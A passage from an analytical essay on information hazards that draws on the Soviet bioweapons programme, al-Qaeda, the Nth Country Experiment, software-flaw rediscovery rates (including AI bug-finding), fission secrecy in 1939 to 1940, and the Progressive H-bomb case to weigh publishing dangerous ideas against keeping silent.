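The Soviet programme also began soon after the Protocol. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes it to what Russia had just been through. German gas had convinced the Bolsheviks that they needed chemical weapons, and the army's chemical agency set up a small biological laboratory. Typhus had infected 20 to 30 million people between 1918 and 1922, so Soviet commanders already knew that disease could destroy an army. In 1928 the agency's head reported that biological warfare was feasible, and a secret decree established the programme. The Protocol plays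 no part in this explanation, although a historian who knew only the dates could have concluded that it inspired the Soviet programme, as people say it inspired Ishii.

### American deception and the Soviet programme

The next case also raises the question of whether telling a rival that a weapon interests you makes the rival want it. However, it involves a secret falsehood, so it is neither a public warning nor an information hazard by Bostrom's definition.

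From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, to send Soviet scientists in the wrong direction. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The deception should have ended with it, but a double agent then passed on messages that the programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of the year. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved an enormous expansion of its own programme. A few months later the Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons, which it then violated for about two decades.

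Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, suggested in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had been too clever and that its false reports had encouraged the Soviet effort. A newsletter extract in Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* describes him telling a conference that a related deception about nerve gas, a double-agent operation by the FBI and the Army, may have spurred the Soviets to make more lethal weapons.

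According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and the microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, and thought it might have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as saying it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

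Two years later, one of the two sounded much more sceptical in testimony to Congress. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The two positions are compatible, since false reports could have increased the amount of anthrax without causing the programme. But the later one leaves little support for the common, stronger claim that the deception caused the programme.

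Leitenberg's documentary evidence is that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. The CISSM slides add that it does not appear in any known version of the 1971 memorandum in which Soviet scientists proposed the expansion, and that no informant had heard of it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the papers begin some fifteen years after the decision and, according to Zilinskas, all the Soviet documents from the time of the decision remain secret. Officials did tell scientists at military institutes that the Americans were doing the same work. They may have believed it because of the double agent or because they had always suspected the Americans, or they may have found it convenient to tell the staff.

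Other causes were certainly enough to drive the Soviet program. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons for more than forty years. Its biologists had fallen far behind the West, and Zilinskas describes them "playing the military card" to win money for genetic engineering. The American withdrawal also gave the Soviet military a chance to get ahead. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems, though its stockpile still contained only conventional strains and the delivery systems could not reach most of the United States. In 1979, an accident at one plant killed at least 68 people.

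Ordinary American publications seem to have helped this programme more than the deception did. Leitenberg says that the programme benefited from two works by Theodor Rosebury, a scientist in the wartime American programme, and that Soviet engineers apparently copied weapon designs from carelessly released Pentagon reports. Those designs were data hazards about existing weapons, so they are little evidence about the effect of warnings. Rosebury's second book is closer to a public warning. He wrote it in 1949 for general readers, as a plea against germ warfare, and fifty years later it was on the reading list that Zawahiri sent with his message.

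### What attackers copy

These cases suggest that adversaries pay more attention to what others have done than to public warnings. Tenet attributed al-Qaeda's interest to an attack that had already happened. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of research in the later Soviet programme could already be seen in the American one before 1969. Harmouch reports that al-Qaeda manuals repeat a slogan that your weapon should be the one your enemy uses. Harmouch also reports that the group's propagandists commented on the economic and social damage from COVID-19, which no warning had conveyed as vividly.

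Much research on terrorism supports this. The historian Bruce Hoffman has long argued that terrorists, though radical in their politics, are conservative in their methods. Guns and bombs account for the great majority of attacks. A group that tries something unfamiliar risks its money, members and reputation on a method that may fail, while a bomb will probably work. When groups change their methods, they mostly adapt what has worked for others. Even the attacks of September 2001 combined two familiar tactics, hijacking and suicide attack.

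On this view, most terrorists would ignore a catalogue of unbuilt technologies, because nothing in it has worked yet. The exceptions are the groups that care most about scale. Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and trained scientists, and it tried anthrax before nerve gas, but it managed only to release a harmless vaccine strain from the top of a Tokyo building in 1993. Al-Qaeda's leaders reportedly called off a plan to use poison gas in the New York subway because they wanted something bigger, so ease was not the deciding factor. Such groups would be more interested in a ranking by destructive power than in one by ease of use.

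Interest did not give either group the ability. The Combating Terrorism Center article notes that even the American and Soviet programmes, with large teams of specialists, had to give up some lines of research. It adds that the jihadist manuals then online barely covered biological agents and included some useless procedures. Harmouch argues that technology has since lowered these barriers while intelligence agencies see less of what al-Qaeda is doing. If so, a warning like the one that led to a failed project in 1999 could lead to a more dangerous project now.

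States are harder to fit into this pattern. The Soviet Union and Japan both had the patience and money to develop weapons that nobody had used on a large scale, and they did so, but the evidence that a warning influenced them is weaker than in any other case. In the one case with good evidence of influence, the adversary could not make the weapon.

### Warnings that left no record

That pattern may only reflect which records survive. Cullison found Zawahiri's message because he needed to replace a computer. According to ArtsJournal (2004), he paid $1,100 for two machines stolen from al-Qaeda's office the night before Kabul fell, one of which held nearly a thousand documents. If the thief had sold them to someone else, the literature might lack its best example of an attention hazard. Other groups may have written similar messages that nobody has found, and a government that keeps its archives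 closed can hide its reasons indefinitely.

The historical record is just as likely to overstate the danger of public warnings as to understate it. An adversary who ignores a warning has no reason to write that down, and historians have little reason to report it. Officials and scientists gave many warnings about new weapons in the twentieth century, and for most of them there is no known case of an adversary acting on the warning. Counting only the famous cases therefore makes warnings look much more dangerous than they are. Saying nothing can also be risky, since a sudden silence has alerted an adversary too.

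A rough calculation shows how little we can infer from the known cases. Suppose that experts have issued 200 warnings, that each had the same chance a of prompting an adversary to act, and that outsiders later obtained the evidence in a share c of the cases where one did. The expected number of documented cases is 200 × a × c. A single documented case therefore suggests that a is about 5% if outsiders obtain evidence in one case in ten, but 50% if they obtain it in only one in a hundred. In the earlier example, publishing was the better choice at 5% and silence at 50%, whichever rediscovery rate was used. All these numbers are invented, but nobody has good ones to replace them. Getting them would mean searching captured archives for the warnings that adversaries read and dismissed, as well as the ones they followed.

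## Would attackers have found the idea anyway?

Nobody knows how often a warning prompts an attacker to act, but many people who favour open discussion think this hardly matters, because attackers would have had the idea anyway. Their argument rests on counterfactual availability, which means how likely attackers are to find an idea if nobody publishes it. In full, it goes like this:

1. The dangerous possibility is obvious to anyone who knows the field.
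2. Attackers who could build the weapon know the field.
3. So they have already thought of it, or soon will.
4. Discussing it in public therefore costs little.
5. Defenders need the discussion, because they can't prepare for a danger that nobody mentions.
6. So silence handicaps only the defenders.

If the possibility is obvious to anyone who knows the field, though, defenders should have noticed it too and wouldn't need the warning. Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that defenders need publicity to get funding. In that case, publication works by persuading funders rather than informing defenders, and it might persuade an attacker's funders too.

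### Public, known and chosen

People who call a dangerous idea obvious may mean that it is public, that attackers know it, or that attackers would think it worth their time and money. Usually they show that it is public, for instance by finding it in an old journal, and conclude from this that attackers would pursue it.

Al-Qaeda's history shows that attackers can overlook an idea even when it is public. Rosebury's book on germ warfare had been public for about fifty years when warnings from al-Qaeda's enemies drew Zawahiri's attention to such weapons.

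An attention hazard can exist even if attackers already know the idea. The hypothetical attacker had already thought of all 200 options, but the published list of ten still saved more than 20 years of searching on average. The hazard would have disappeared only if the attacker had already ranked the options as well as the experts did.

Software provides some evidence that choosing what to attack is a separate step from learning what could be attacked. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, the security company VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. Some attacks surely went unnoticed, and many flaws are not worth attacking, but attackers seem to have passed over nearly all of these flaws. When they do choose a flaw, they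 act quickly. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) covers flaws that a US government agency listed as under attack within 90 days of their publication. In every year since 2022, the median time from publication to listing was between two and five days.

The rediscovery rate λ in the earlier model should therefore measure how often attackers think of a weapon and choose to build it, since an idea they put aside leads to no attack. If attackers have a 10% chance each year of thinking of a weapon, but only a one-in-five chance of then choosing to build it, λ is about 2% a year. That is below the break-even rate of 3.6% in the earlier example, although 10% is well above it.

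### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known test of what outsiders can work out for themselves is the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might get the bomb next. In 1964, Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon without any secret information (National Security Archive, 2025). A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined the following year.

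The physicists could use published literature and unclassified computing help. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expressions could give them a hint. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. Dobson recalled that after their last briefing, an experienced weapons designer told them their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima.

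When the government released part of the report in 2003, it caused a stir because, as Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, an official study had concluded that there were "essentially no secrets left" in bomb design. According to the Nuclear Museum, two of the laboratory's own reviewers wrote a critique in which Livermore's more advanced calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures, but censors have blacked out so much of it that it is unclear how serious the disagreement was.

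Even if the design was sound, the experiment supports the availability argument less than people tend to assume. Everyone had known since 1945 that an atomic bomb works, and the laboratory told the physicists to design one, so they never had to think of the weapon or choose it over others. The physicists themselves counted "knowing that a bomb could be built" among their advantages over the scientists of the Manhattan Project. They showed that withholding a design may not protect it for long once capable people want it, which is a point about data hazards. An American journalist later made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb with an article built from open sources. The experiment didn't test idea and attention hazards, which are the main hazards of a catalogue of unbuilt technologies.

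The three physicists were also not typical. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They had only a design, and obtaining the nuclear material was, and still is, the greater obstacle.

The physicists in the experiment knew of two basic designs and chose the harder one, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. The reviewers remarked that a government in a hurry might have preferred the quicker design. People with access to the same library can evidently rank their options differently, so an analyst who finds an option attractive can't assume that an attacker would.

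The US Department of Energy still keeps secret both the design and the list of public sources that the physicists used. The department presumably worries that the list would show readers which publications matter, which makes it a clear example of an attention hazard.

### How often people find the same software flaw

There is no record of how often people independently think of the same weapon, so the main source of numbers on rediscovery is software flaws, whose discoveries are often recorded. These numbers matter to governments because intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret to spy on people, which is much riskier if somebody else will soon find the same flaw.

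Two studies from 2017 reached different answers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's study for RAND, examined the secret stock of a private group that found software flaws and wrote programs to exploit them. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used public records for the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL.

| | Ablon | Herr and colleagues |
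|---|---|---|
| **Flaws studied** | 207, from a private group's stock | More than 2,600, reported to software makers |
| **What counts as rediscovery** | Someone else finds the flaw and makes it public | Someone else reports the same flaw, usually before the fix |
| **Result** | 5.7% in a year, 0.87% in 90 days | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

Much of the gap probably comes from who was looking and what they were looking for. RAND chose its group as a stand-in for a government agency, and such groups want flaws that give access to well-protected systems. The flaws in the public records were serious too, but they were in popular products, where many people look for flaws and companies pay for reports. Herr and colleagues found only two repeats among 57 flaws in OpenSSL. They also cite Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, where about 17% of the most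 serious flaws were reported more than once, compared with 28% in the next tier down.

The method of counting also matters. Ablon's 5.7% is the median of yearly snapshots of the whole stock of flaws. In the same research, flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. At a constant rate, that would mean about 13.5% a year, slightly more than Herr and colleagues' overall figure. Flaws may become public without being rediscovered, so 13.5% isn't necessarily a better estimate of rediscovery, but 5.7% is too low as an estimate of how many secret flaws become public each year.

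Neither study measured how often an enemy finds a flaw. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, RAND asked a different question from the one that most worries critics of government secrecy. Ablon acknowledged that comparing several private stocks of flaws would be ideal, which rival spy agencies are unlikely to arrange. Herr and colleagues think their own rates are too low because criminals don't report the flaws they find.

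Rediscovery can also come in bursts, whereas the earlier model assumes a constant rate. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for a little over two years before two teams found it within days of each other. Years without a discovery are weak evidence that an idea is safe from discovery, because whatever leads one person to it may be leading others there too.

AI has made it common for several people to find the same software flaw separately. Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, told a security mailing list in May that "maybe a third" of the valid flaws people reported to the project came in more than once. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, wrote in the same discussion that different groups were reporting the same flaw within days of each other. According to the kernel's new guidance, quoted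 in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, findings made with AI surface among several researchers "often on the same day".

In direct comparisons between AI models, however, most of the reported flaws were found by only one model. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo had three leading models search the same three programs. Of the 121 distinct potential flaws they found, 1 was found by all three models, 20 by two, and each of the other 100 by only one. In *CyberGym* (2025), two OpenAI models found 7 and 22 previously unknown flaws, with 4 in common.

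*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Google's AI bug-finder with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software generated inputs until something breaks. Over six months of normal use on part of Chrome, 25% of the flaws they found were the same. Groß thought this method underestimates the overlap, presumably because engineers fix a flaw soon after one tool reports it, before the other can find it. In dedicated experiments, the overlap was about 60%.

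These results are compatible because Echo ran three different models, while the maintainers of a famous project hear from many people using the same few tools on the same code. Even when searchers work independently, a flaw is more likely to be found if there are more of them. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% with 10 searchers and 39% with 500. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 people and organisations credited with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and most of the credits went to first-time finders.

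Using a rediscovery rate from software for an entry in a catalogue of weapons would therefore be a mistake. Both of the 2017 rates are above the 3.6% break-even point in the earlier example, so an analyst who used either would publish. But those rates come from a field where companies pay strangers to search and a failed attempt costs almost nothing. Far fewer people are looking for new ways to start a pandemic.

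Ablon points out that a low rediscovery rate may also mean that flaws are plentiful, in which case fixing one gives only modest protection because attackers will find another. The same could be true of weapons. It is much safer to claim that attackers would have found some dangerous idea than that they would have found a particular one, but the safer claim supports a different policy. If there are many comparable options, publishing one to prepare a specific defence does little good, and defenders should prefer measures that work against most of them.

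### Two security cultures

Computer-security researchers learn to try to break every new system, explain publicly how they did it, and distrust anyone who tells them not to ask. Many people in biosecurity discourage colleagues from looking for new dangers and say little about the ones they find. People who move from computer security to biosecurity may well suspect a cover-up, and those who move the other way may be appalled.

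The two groups could agree on how likely attackers are to find an idea and still disagree about publishing it, because a wrong guess can do longer-lasting harm in biology than in software. When a programmer wrongly assumes that attackers already know a flaw and publishes it, the damage lasts until the maker issues a fix and users install it. In biology there may be no fix for decades, and nobody can withdraw an idea once people have read it. Silence is easier to reverse, since an analyst who keeps quiet this year can still publish next year.

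The earlier model can show when that year of delay is worthwhile. Suppose the analyst doesn't know whether the rediscovery rate is 5% or 1%, but could find out by spending a year on discreet inquiries. If it is 5%, the analyst publishes a year late, and the chance of an undefended attack rises from 45% to 48%. If it is 1%, the analyst stays silent, and the chance is 14% instead of the 33% from publishing at once. The inquiry is worth the delay if there is more than about a one-in-eight chance that the rate is 1%. As before, the numbers are invented, and real inquiries would be less conclusive. But when a defence takes a decade, the belief that attackers probably know the idea already seems a poor reason to skip the inquiry.

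In software, the same calculation now often favours disclosing flaws quickly. Giving a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw made sense when the chance of someone else publishing it in that time was below 1%, as in RAND's data. It makes less sense if a third of flaws are reported twice. According to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026), the kernel's maintainers now generally treat flaws found with AI as public from the start, because secrecy achieves little when several people can find the same flaw with common tools. They still ask people not to post the input that triggers the flaw, and to send it privately if a maintainer wants it, so they too withhold the data hazard while accepting that the idea is public.

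Bagnall raised a good objection to complete openness. AI also makes it easier to work out an attack from a fix or an announcement, so it matters more than before that everyone installs the fix at the same time. Lbath and colleagues report demonstrations in which AI models worked out such attacks within hours. But in a sample of 1,417 published cases, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Large organisations can then take more than six months to update 90% of their machines. So far, records of real attacks show no clear sign that attackers have become faster, though they may not be using these tools at scale yet.

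Some software never gets fixed. When outsiders reported weaknesses in bulk to software projects, between 5% and 26% of the reports led to a fix. For a device that nobody maintains, the biologist's caution fits better than the programmer's openness. And some biological weaknesses are more like software. A company that makes DNA to order can add a sequence to its screening list far sooner than anyone can develop a vaccine. An analyst should therefore ask how quickly and completely defenders could fix the particular weakness, rather than simply follow the habits of its field.

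### A test of obviousness

An analyst who calls an idea obvious should be able to say who has already said it. A passing remark in a specialist journal is poor evidence that attackers know something, especially if the writer didn't present it as a danger. Repetition can also mislead, because ten articles that rely on one source amount to one discovery. Herr and colleagues lowered their first estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered when they found that many apparent rediscoveries were a single person or Google's own testing system reporting the same flaw again. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules of known life, had appeared in print well before scientists warned about them, but that alone doesn't show that any attacker was interested.

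The analyst next needs to establish how many steps separate the idea from common knowledge. If a reader has an even chance of making each of five steps, only about 3% of readers will make them all. Analysts are bad at counting their own steps, because an idea looks simple once they have had it. A small version of the Nth Country Experiment would be more reliable. The analyst could give the relevant background to a few trusted people who haven't heard the idea and ask them what dangers they see, without reacting to their answers. Unlike the Livermore physicists, these people would have to think of the weapon themselves. If several of them name the idea within an afternoon, it is obvious. If none does, the result is less clear. A panel of five has a 17% chance of missing an idea that 30% of such people would have, and there are more than five potential attackers.

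Finally, the analyst should ask whether naming the idea would change its rank among known options. The same panel can rank a list of these options before and after reading the proposed entry. If the idea was already near the top, the entry adds little. After Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, one more article observing that terrorists might use nerve gas was unlikely to change anybody's plans. If the idea jumps from fortieth place to second, its appeal was not obvious, even if many people had already published it. A catalogue's compilers should expect such jumps, because they are compiling it largely to move neglected dangers up the list.

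## What happened when nuclear ideas were made secret before anyone had them?

Someone with an idea that isn't obvious may be able to delay everyone else by keeping quiet. Physicists tried this with nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940. After the war, the US Congress went further and made nuclear ideas secret before anyone had them, no matter who came up with them.

### Szilard's campaign

The physicists' campaign began with Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared from the start what it might lead to. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard's British colleagues thought his chain reaction would not work and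 suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

In January 1939 Szilard, then in New York, heard about the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

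A chain reaction was possible only if a splitting uranium atom released neutrons, and only two groups were then trying to find out whether it did, one at Columbia and one in Paris led by Frédéric Joliot. In a memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled writing to Joliot on 2 February to propose that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if neutrons appeared. The letter said a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other things and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

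The Columbia group had just found the same thing. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with a majority of his colleagues, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard and his friends then recruited other physicists surprisingly fast. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr joined although he doubted the plan would work. The editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers, also helped. On 31 March the organisers cabled Paris to ask the French to join.

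The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because a news service had already told the American press about similar work in Washington. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had already printed. Weart thinks the news service probably added to the trouble in March by wrongly reporting that the Americans had beaten the French to their discovery. The French also refused because Joliot disliked secrecy, his team needed published results to raise money for nuclear power, and they expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

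On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The figure was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one scientist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. Both countries then started official research programmes. This is much better evidence that publication can alert a government than most stories about public warnings. However, the French had published a scientific result rather than a warning, and every nuclear laboratory already knew about fission.

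A second attempt succeeded, partly because the war had started. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after September 1939. The US government would do nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors. Fermi "really lost his temper" when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor, but he agreed when a senior colleague at Columbia asked. In June, two Berkeley physicists who hadn't seen the connection with fission published a revealing result, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, and within weeks his committee was screening every American paper on fission. It passed sensitive papers to a small circle of researchers,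 and Breit intended to publish them later with their original dates so that nobody would lose credit.

The carbon measurement is the strongest evidence that this silence made a difference. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong, and turned to a much rarer material, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, though a German reactor would still have been a long way from a German bomb. The silence also misled allies, because Joliot's colleagues, who fled to England in 1940, had chosen the same rare material, and the British followed their lead without having been told about carbon.

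### What Flyorov noticed

The lack of publications also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, to the secrecy. He was up for a Stalin Prize with a colleague, but the referee advised against it because foreign scientists had shown no interest in their discovery. Early in 1942 Flyorov looked through the foreign journals and found nothing about nuclear fission, and nothing by Fermi, Szilard or the other leading names. He concluded that the Americans had made the research secret, and wrote to Stalin that it was essential "not to lose any time in building the uranium bomb". That October Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet bomb project. The historian David Holloway told this story in a 1979 paper, which the House Committee on Government Operations quoted in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

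Flyorov could notice the gap without inside knowledge. TIME, a magazine for general readers, reported that American journals had adopted "voluntary censorship", that the *Physical Review* had shrunk to one issue a month, and that other journals were starting to get thinner.

The letter's effect is harder to judge. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on British plans for a bomb, so Stalin might have approved a project without Flyorov. Flyorov could tell from the missing papers that the Americans were working on something, but not what they had found. Soviet physicists, like the Germans, did not at first seriously consider carbon. In this report's terms, the silence created an attention hazard but protected the data.

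Flyorov could see the gap only because physicists had published on fission for more than a year before they stopped. If the field had been secret from its first experiment, he would have had no missing names to notice.

### Born secret

During the war the Manhattan Project treated all its work as secret, including its own existence. According to Relyea's *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*, its censorship programme covered 370 newspapers and 70 magazines by the spring of 1944, and officials looked into a story in a science-fiction magazine. Peacetime law might have been looser, since the bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 emphasised the free spread of basic science. But early in 1946 the public learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and in April McMahon's committee changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of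 Information" to "Control of Information". The section created the category "Restricted Data", and *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the history blog of that name, describes the new provision as "draconian".

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined Restricted Data as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was information that the new Atomic Energy Commission had decided was safe to publish. The 1954 Act, which opened nuclear power to private companies, added the word "design" to the definition but otherwise left it nearly unchanged. Neither Act uses the phrase "born secret", but their wording makes information about atomic weapons secret from the start, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Atomic weapons information then stays secret until an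 official releases it. According to *Declassifying Classified Information*, the two Acts are the only US laws that have ever classified information directly.

Government lawyers later argued that secrecy had to come before review, because otherwise somebody might disclose sensitive information before the government could assess it. This reasoning is sensible up to a point, since the first person to have a dangerous idea may be a poor judge of the danger. The older law also had a gap. The secretary of war had told senators that the Espionage Act didn't stop private citizens from passing on military information they had discovered themselves. The senators didn't expect the secrets to last, and their report described them as matters of science that other nations "can and will discover".

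### How the law reaches private inventors

The definition of Restricted Data refers to "all data" without specifying whose. In 1947 the attorney general thought Congress had probably meant to include private work, but suggested adding "whatever the source or origin" to remove any doubt. Congress never added the phrase. The Atomic Energy Commission avoided the question through the 1950s by making sure every company working with Restricted Data had signed a contract or an access agreement.

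Around 1960 several companies wanted to do their own research on enriching uranium, and the Commission began to worry about ideas developed without its involvement. From 1964 to 1969 its staff drafted and redrafted a rule for what they called "Private Restricted Data", but the Commission never issued it. A Justice Department lawyer doubted that the Act allowed the rule. The New York City Bar Association called the legal support for it "fragile" and thought it unconstitutional.

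Anyone who makes an invention useful in nuclear energy must report it to the government or apply for a patent. A person who discloses Restricted Data can be imprisoned for ten years if they have reason to believe this will harm the United States or help another country, and for life if they intend it to. But Energy Department officials told Congress in 1980 that the law did not forbid private citizens to possess Restricted Data, and conceded that requiring them to submit it for clearance would be legally difficult. An inventor could therefore keep notes on an idea, but might commit a crime by showing them to a colleague. Lawyers may one day have to decide whether the output of an AI model also counts as Restricted Data.

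The doctrine first affected KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, in 1969. Its scientists were exploring whether lasers could produce controlled nuclear fusion, and its subsidiary KMS Fusion later continued the work. When the company consulted the Commission, officials decided that the research might also be relevant to hydrogen bombs, which meant that a private company was producing information that was secret from birth. The Commission had no rule for this, so it used contracts that paid the company nothing but gave the government a legal basis for controlling what the company disclosed. The Commission's general counsel had objected to this method two years earlier, arguing that governments should govern by rules and not by negotiation.

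### Getting an idea out again

When everything starts out secret, officials decide only what to release. Under the 1946 Act, the five commissioners first had to find that publication would not adversely affect the country's defence. That is hard to say of any nuclear fact, since almost any of them might help an adversary a little. Under the 1954 Act, officials need only find that publication would not create an "undue risk", so they can weigh the risk against the benefits.

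Officials had been making such judgements since August 1945. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable secret, that the bomb worked. Five days later, officials released the Smyth Report. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* gives the rules for what it could include. One test was whether 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover the information within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. This test of counterfactual availability is more precise than the ones most people use today.

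General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, then asked a committee of its leading scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, for a general policy. The committee didn't believe concealing science could make the country safer in the long run. They saw good reason for secrecy if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought secrecy would weaken the United States "disastrously" in about twenty years. In 1946 four senior reviewers wrote that keeping the facts of nature secret for even a year or two was bad for the country.

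The committee also produced a guide that sorted the project's topics by whether officials could release them. The committee recommended that hardly anyone see the whole guide, because it gave an overall picture of the project, and reviewers received only the parts they needed. The scientists evidently understood that a list of secret topics is revealing even without the details.

Release was slow. Reviewers had hundreds of thousands of wartime documents to get through, and had declassified about 500 by the end of 1946.

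### The H-bomb article

For three decades no court had to decide whether the doctrine was constitutional, because people complied with the government's demands. In 1950 the Commission obtained an advance copy of a *Scientific American* article on the hydrogen bomb and asked for cuts. The magazine agreed, and the Commission had 3,000 printed copies destroyed. In 1978 Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard economics student, wrote a long report on atomic bombs, mostly from material in the Library of Congress. Officials told him it contained Restricted Data, and after some argument he handed it over.

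*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, did not give way. Its editors wanted to show that nuclear secrecy kept the public ignorant but did not stop other countries from getting the bomb, so they commissioned an article from Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot who had taken a few science courses in college. Without access to classified documents, Morland spent six months reading, interviewing officials, and visiting weapons plants and museums, and then wrote an account of how a hydrogen bomb works.

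The magazine sent a draft of the article to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, none of whom had seen secret information about hydrogen bombs. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) reports that they found errors, along with some plausible ideas that were new to them, and could not tell how closely the article matched a real weapon. A country that started from it would still need a development effort costing billions of dollars. Most of them saw no harm in publishing it, but one, George Stanford, warned that it might remove some of the mystique around the bomb and set off research that nobody would otherwise have begun. That would be an attention hazard, whether or not the article was correct.

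Another reviewer's copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to publish the article and then passed the copy to the Energy Department. On 27 February 1979 the editors sent the article to the department themselves and asked officials to check the facts. The officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused. The government sued on 8 March, and the next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

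Warren explained his reasons on 26 March in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys", which is the search argument. He cited a mistake that French physicists made in the 1930s in their equations for a chain reaction. No other physicist noticed it for about a year, although the correct idea now seems elementary.

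He then compared the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe press freedom, but a later court could correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He offered the two sides a panel of mediators, but they did not both accept. Because of the "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes, he then granted the government its injunction.

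Warren was right that the harms were unequal and that only one of them was reversible, but he left out how likely the injunction was to prevent the larger harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war is a million times worse than censoring an article. The injunction is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of war by more than one in a million. If there is a 1-in-100 chance that a country would use the article, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that this would cause a war, a completely effective injunction lowers the risk by one in 100,000, which is more than enough. But if the injunction has only a 1-in-20 chance of keeping the information from that country, it lowers the risk by one in two million, and the censorship isn't worth it.

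The information got out within six months. In April the Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain about the government's handling of the case. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*, their letter identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent members of Congress and several newspapers a letter containing much the same information as Morland's article. On 15 September the government obtained an order to stop a student-oriented newspaper in Berkeley from printing Hansen's letter. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not on the government's list of recipients, published it.

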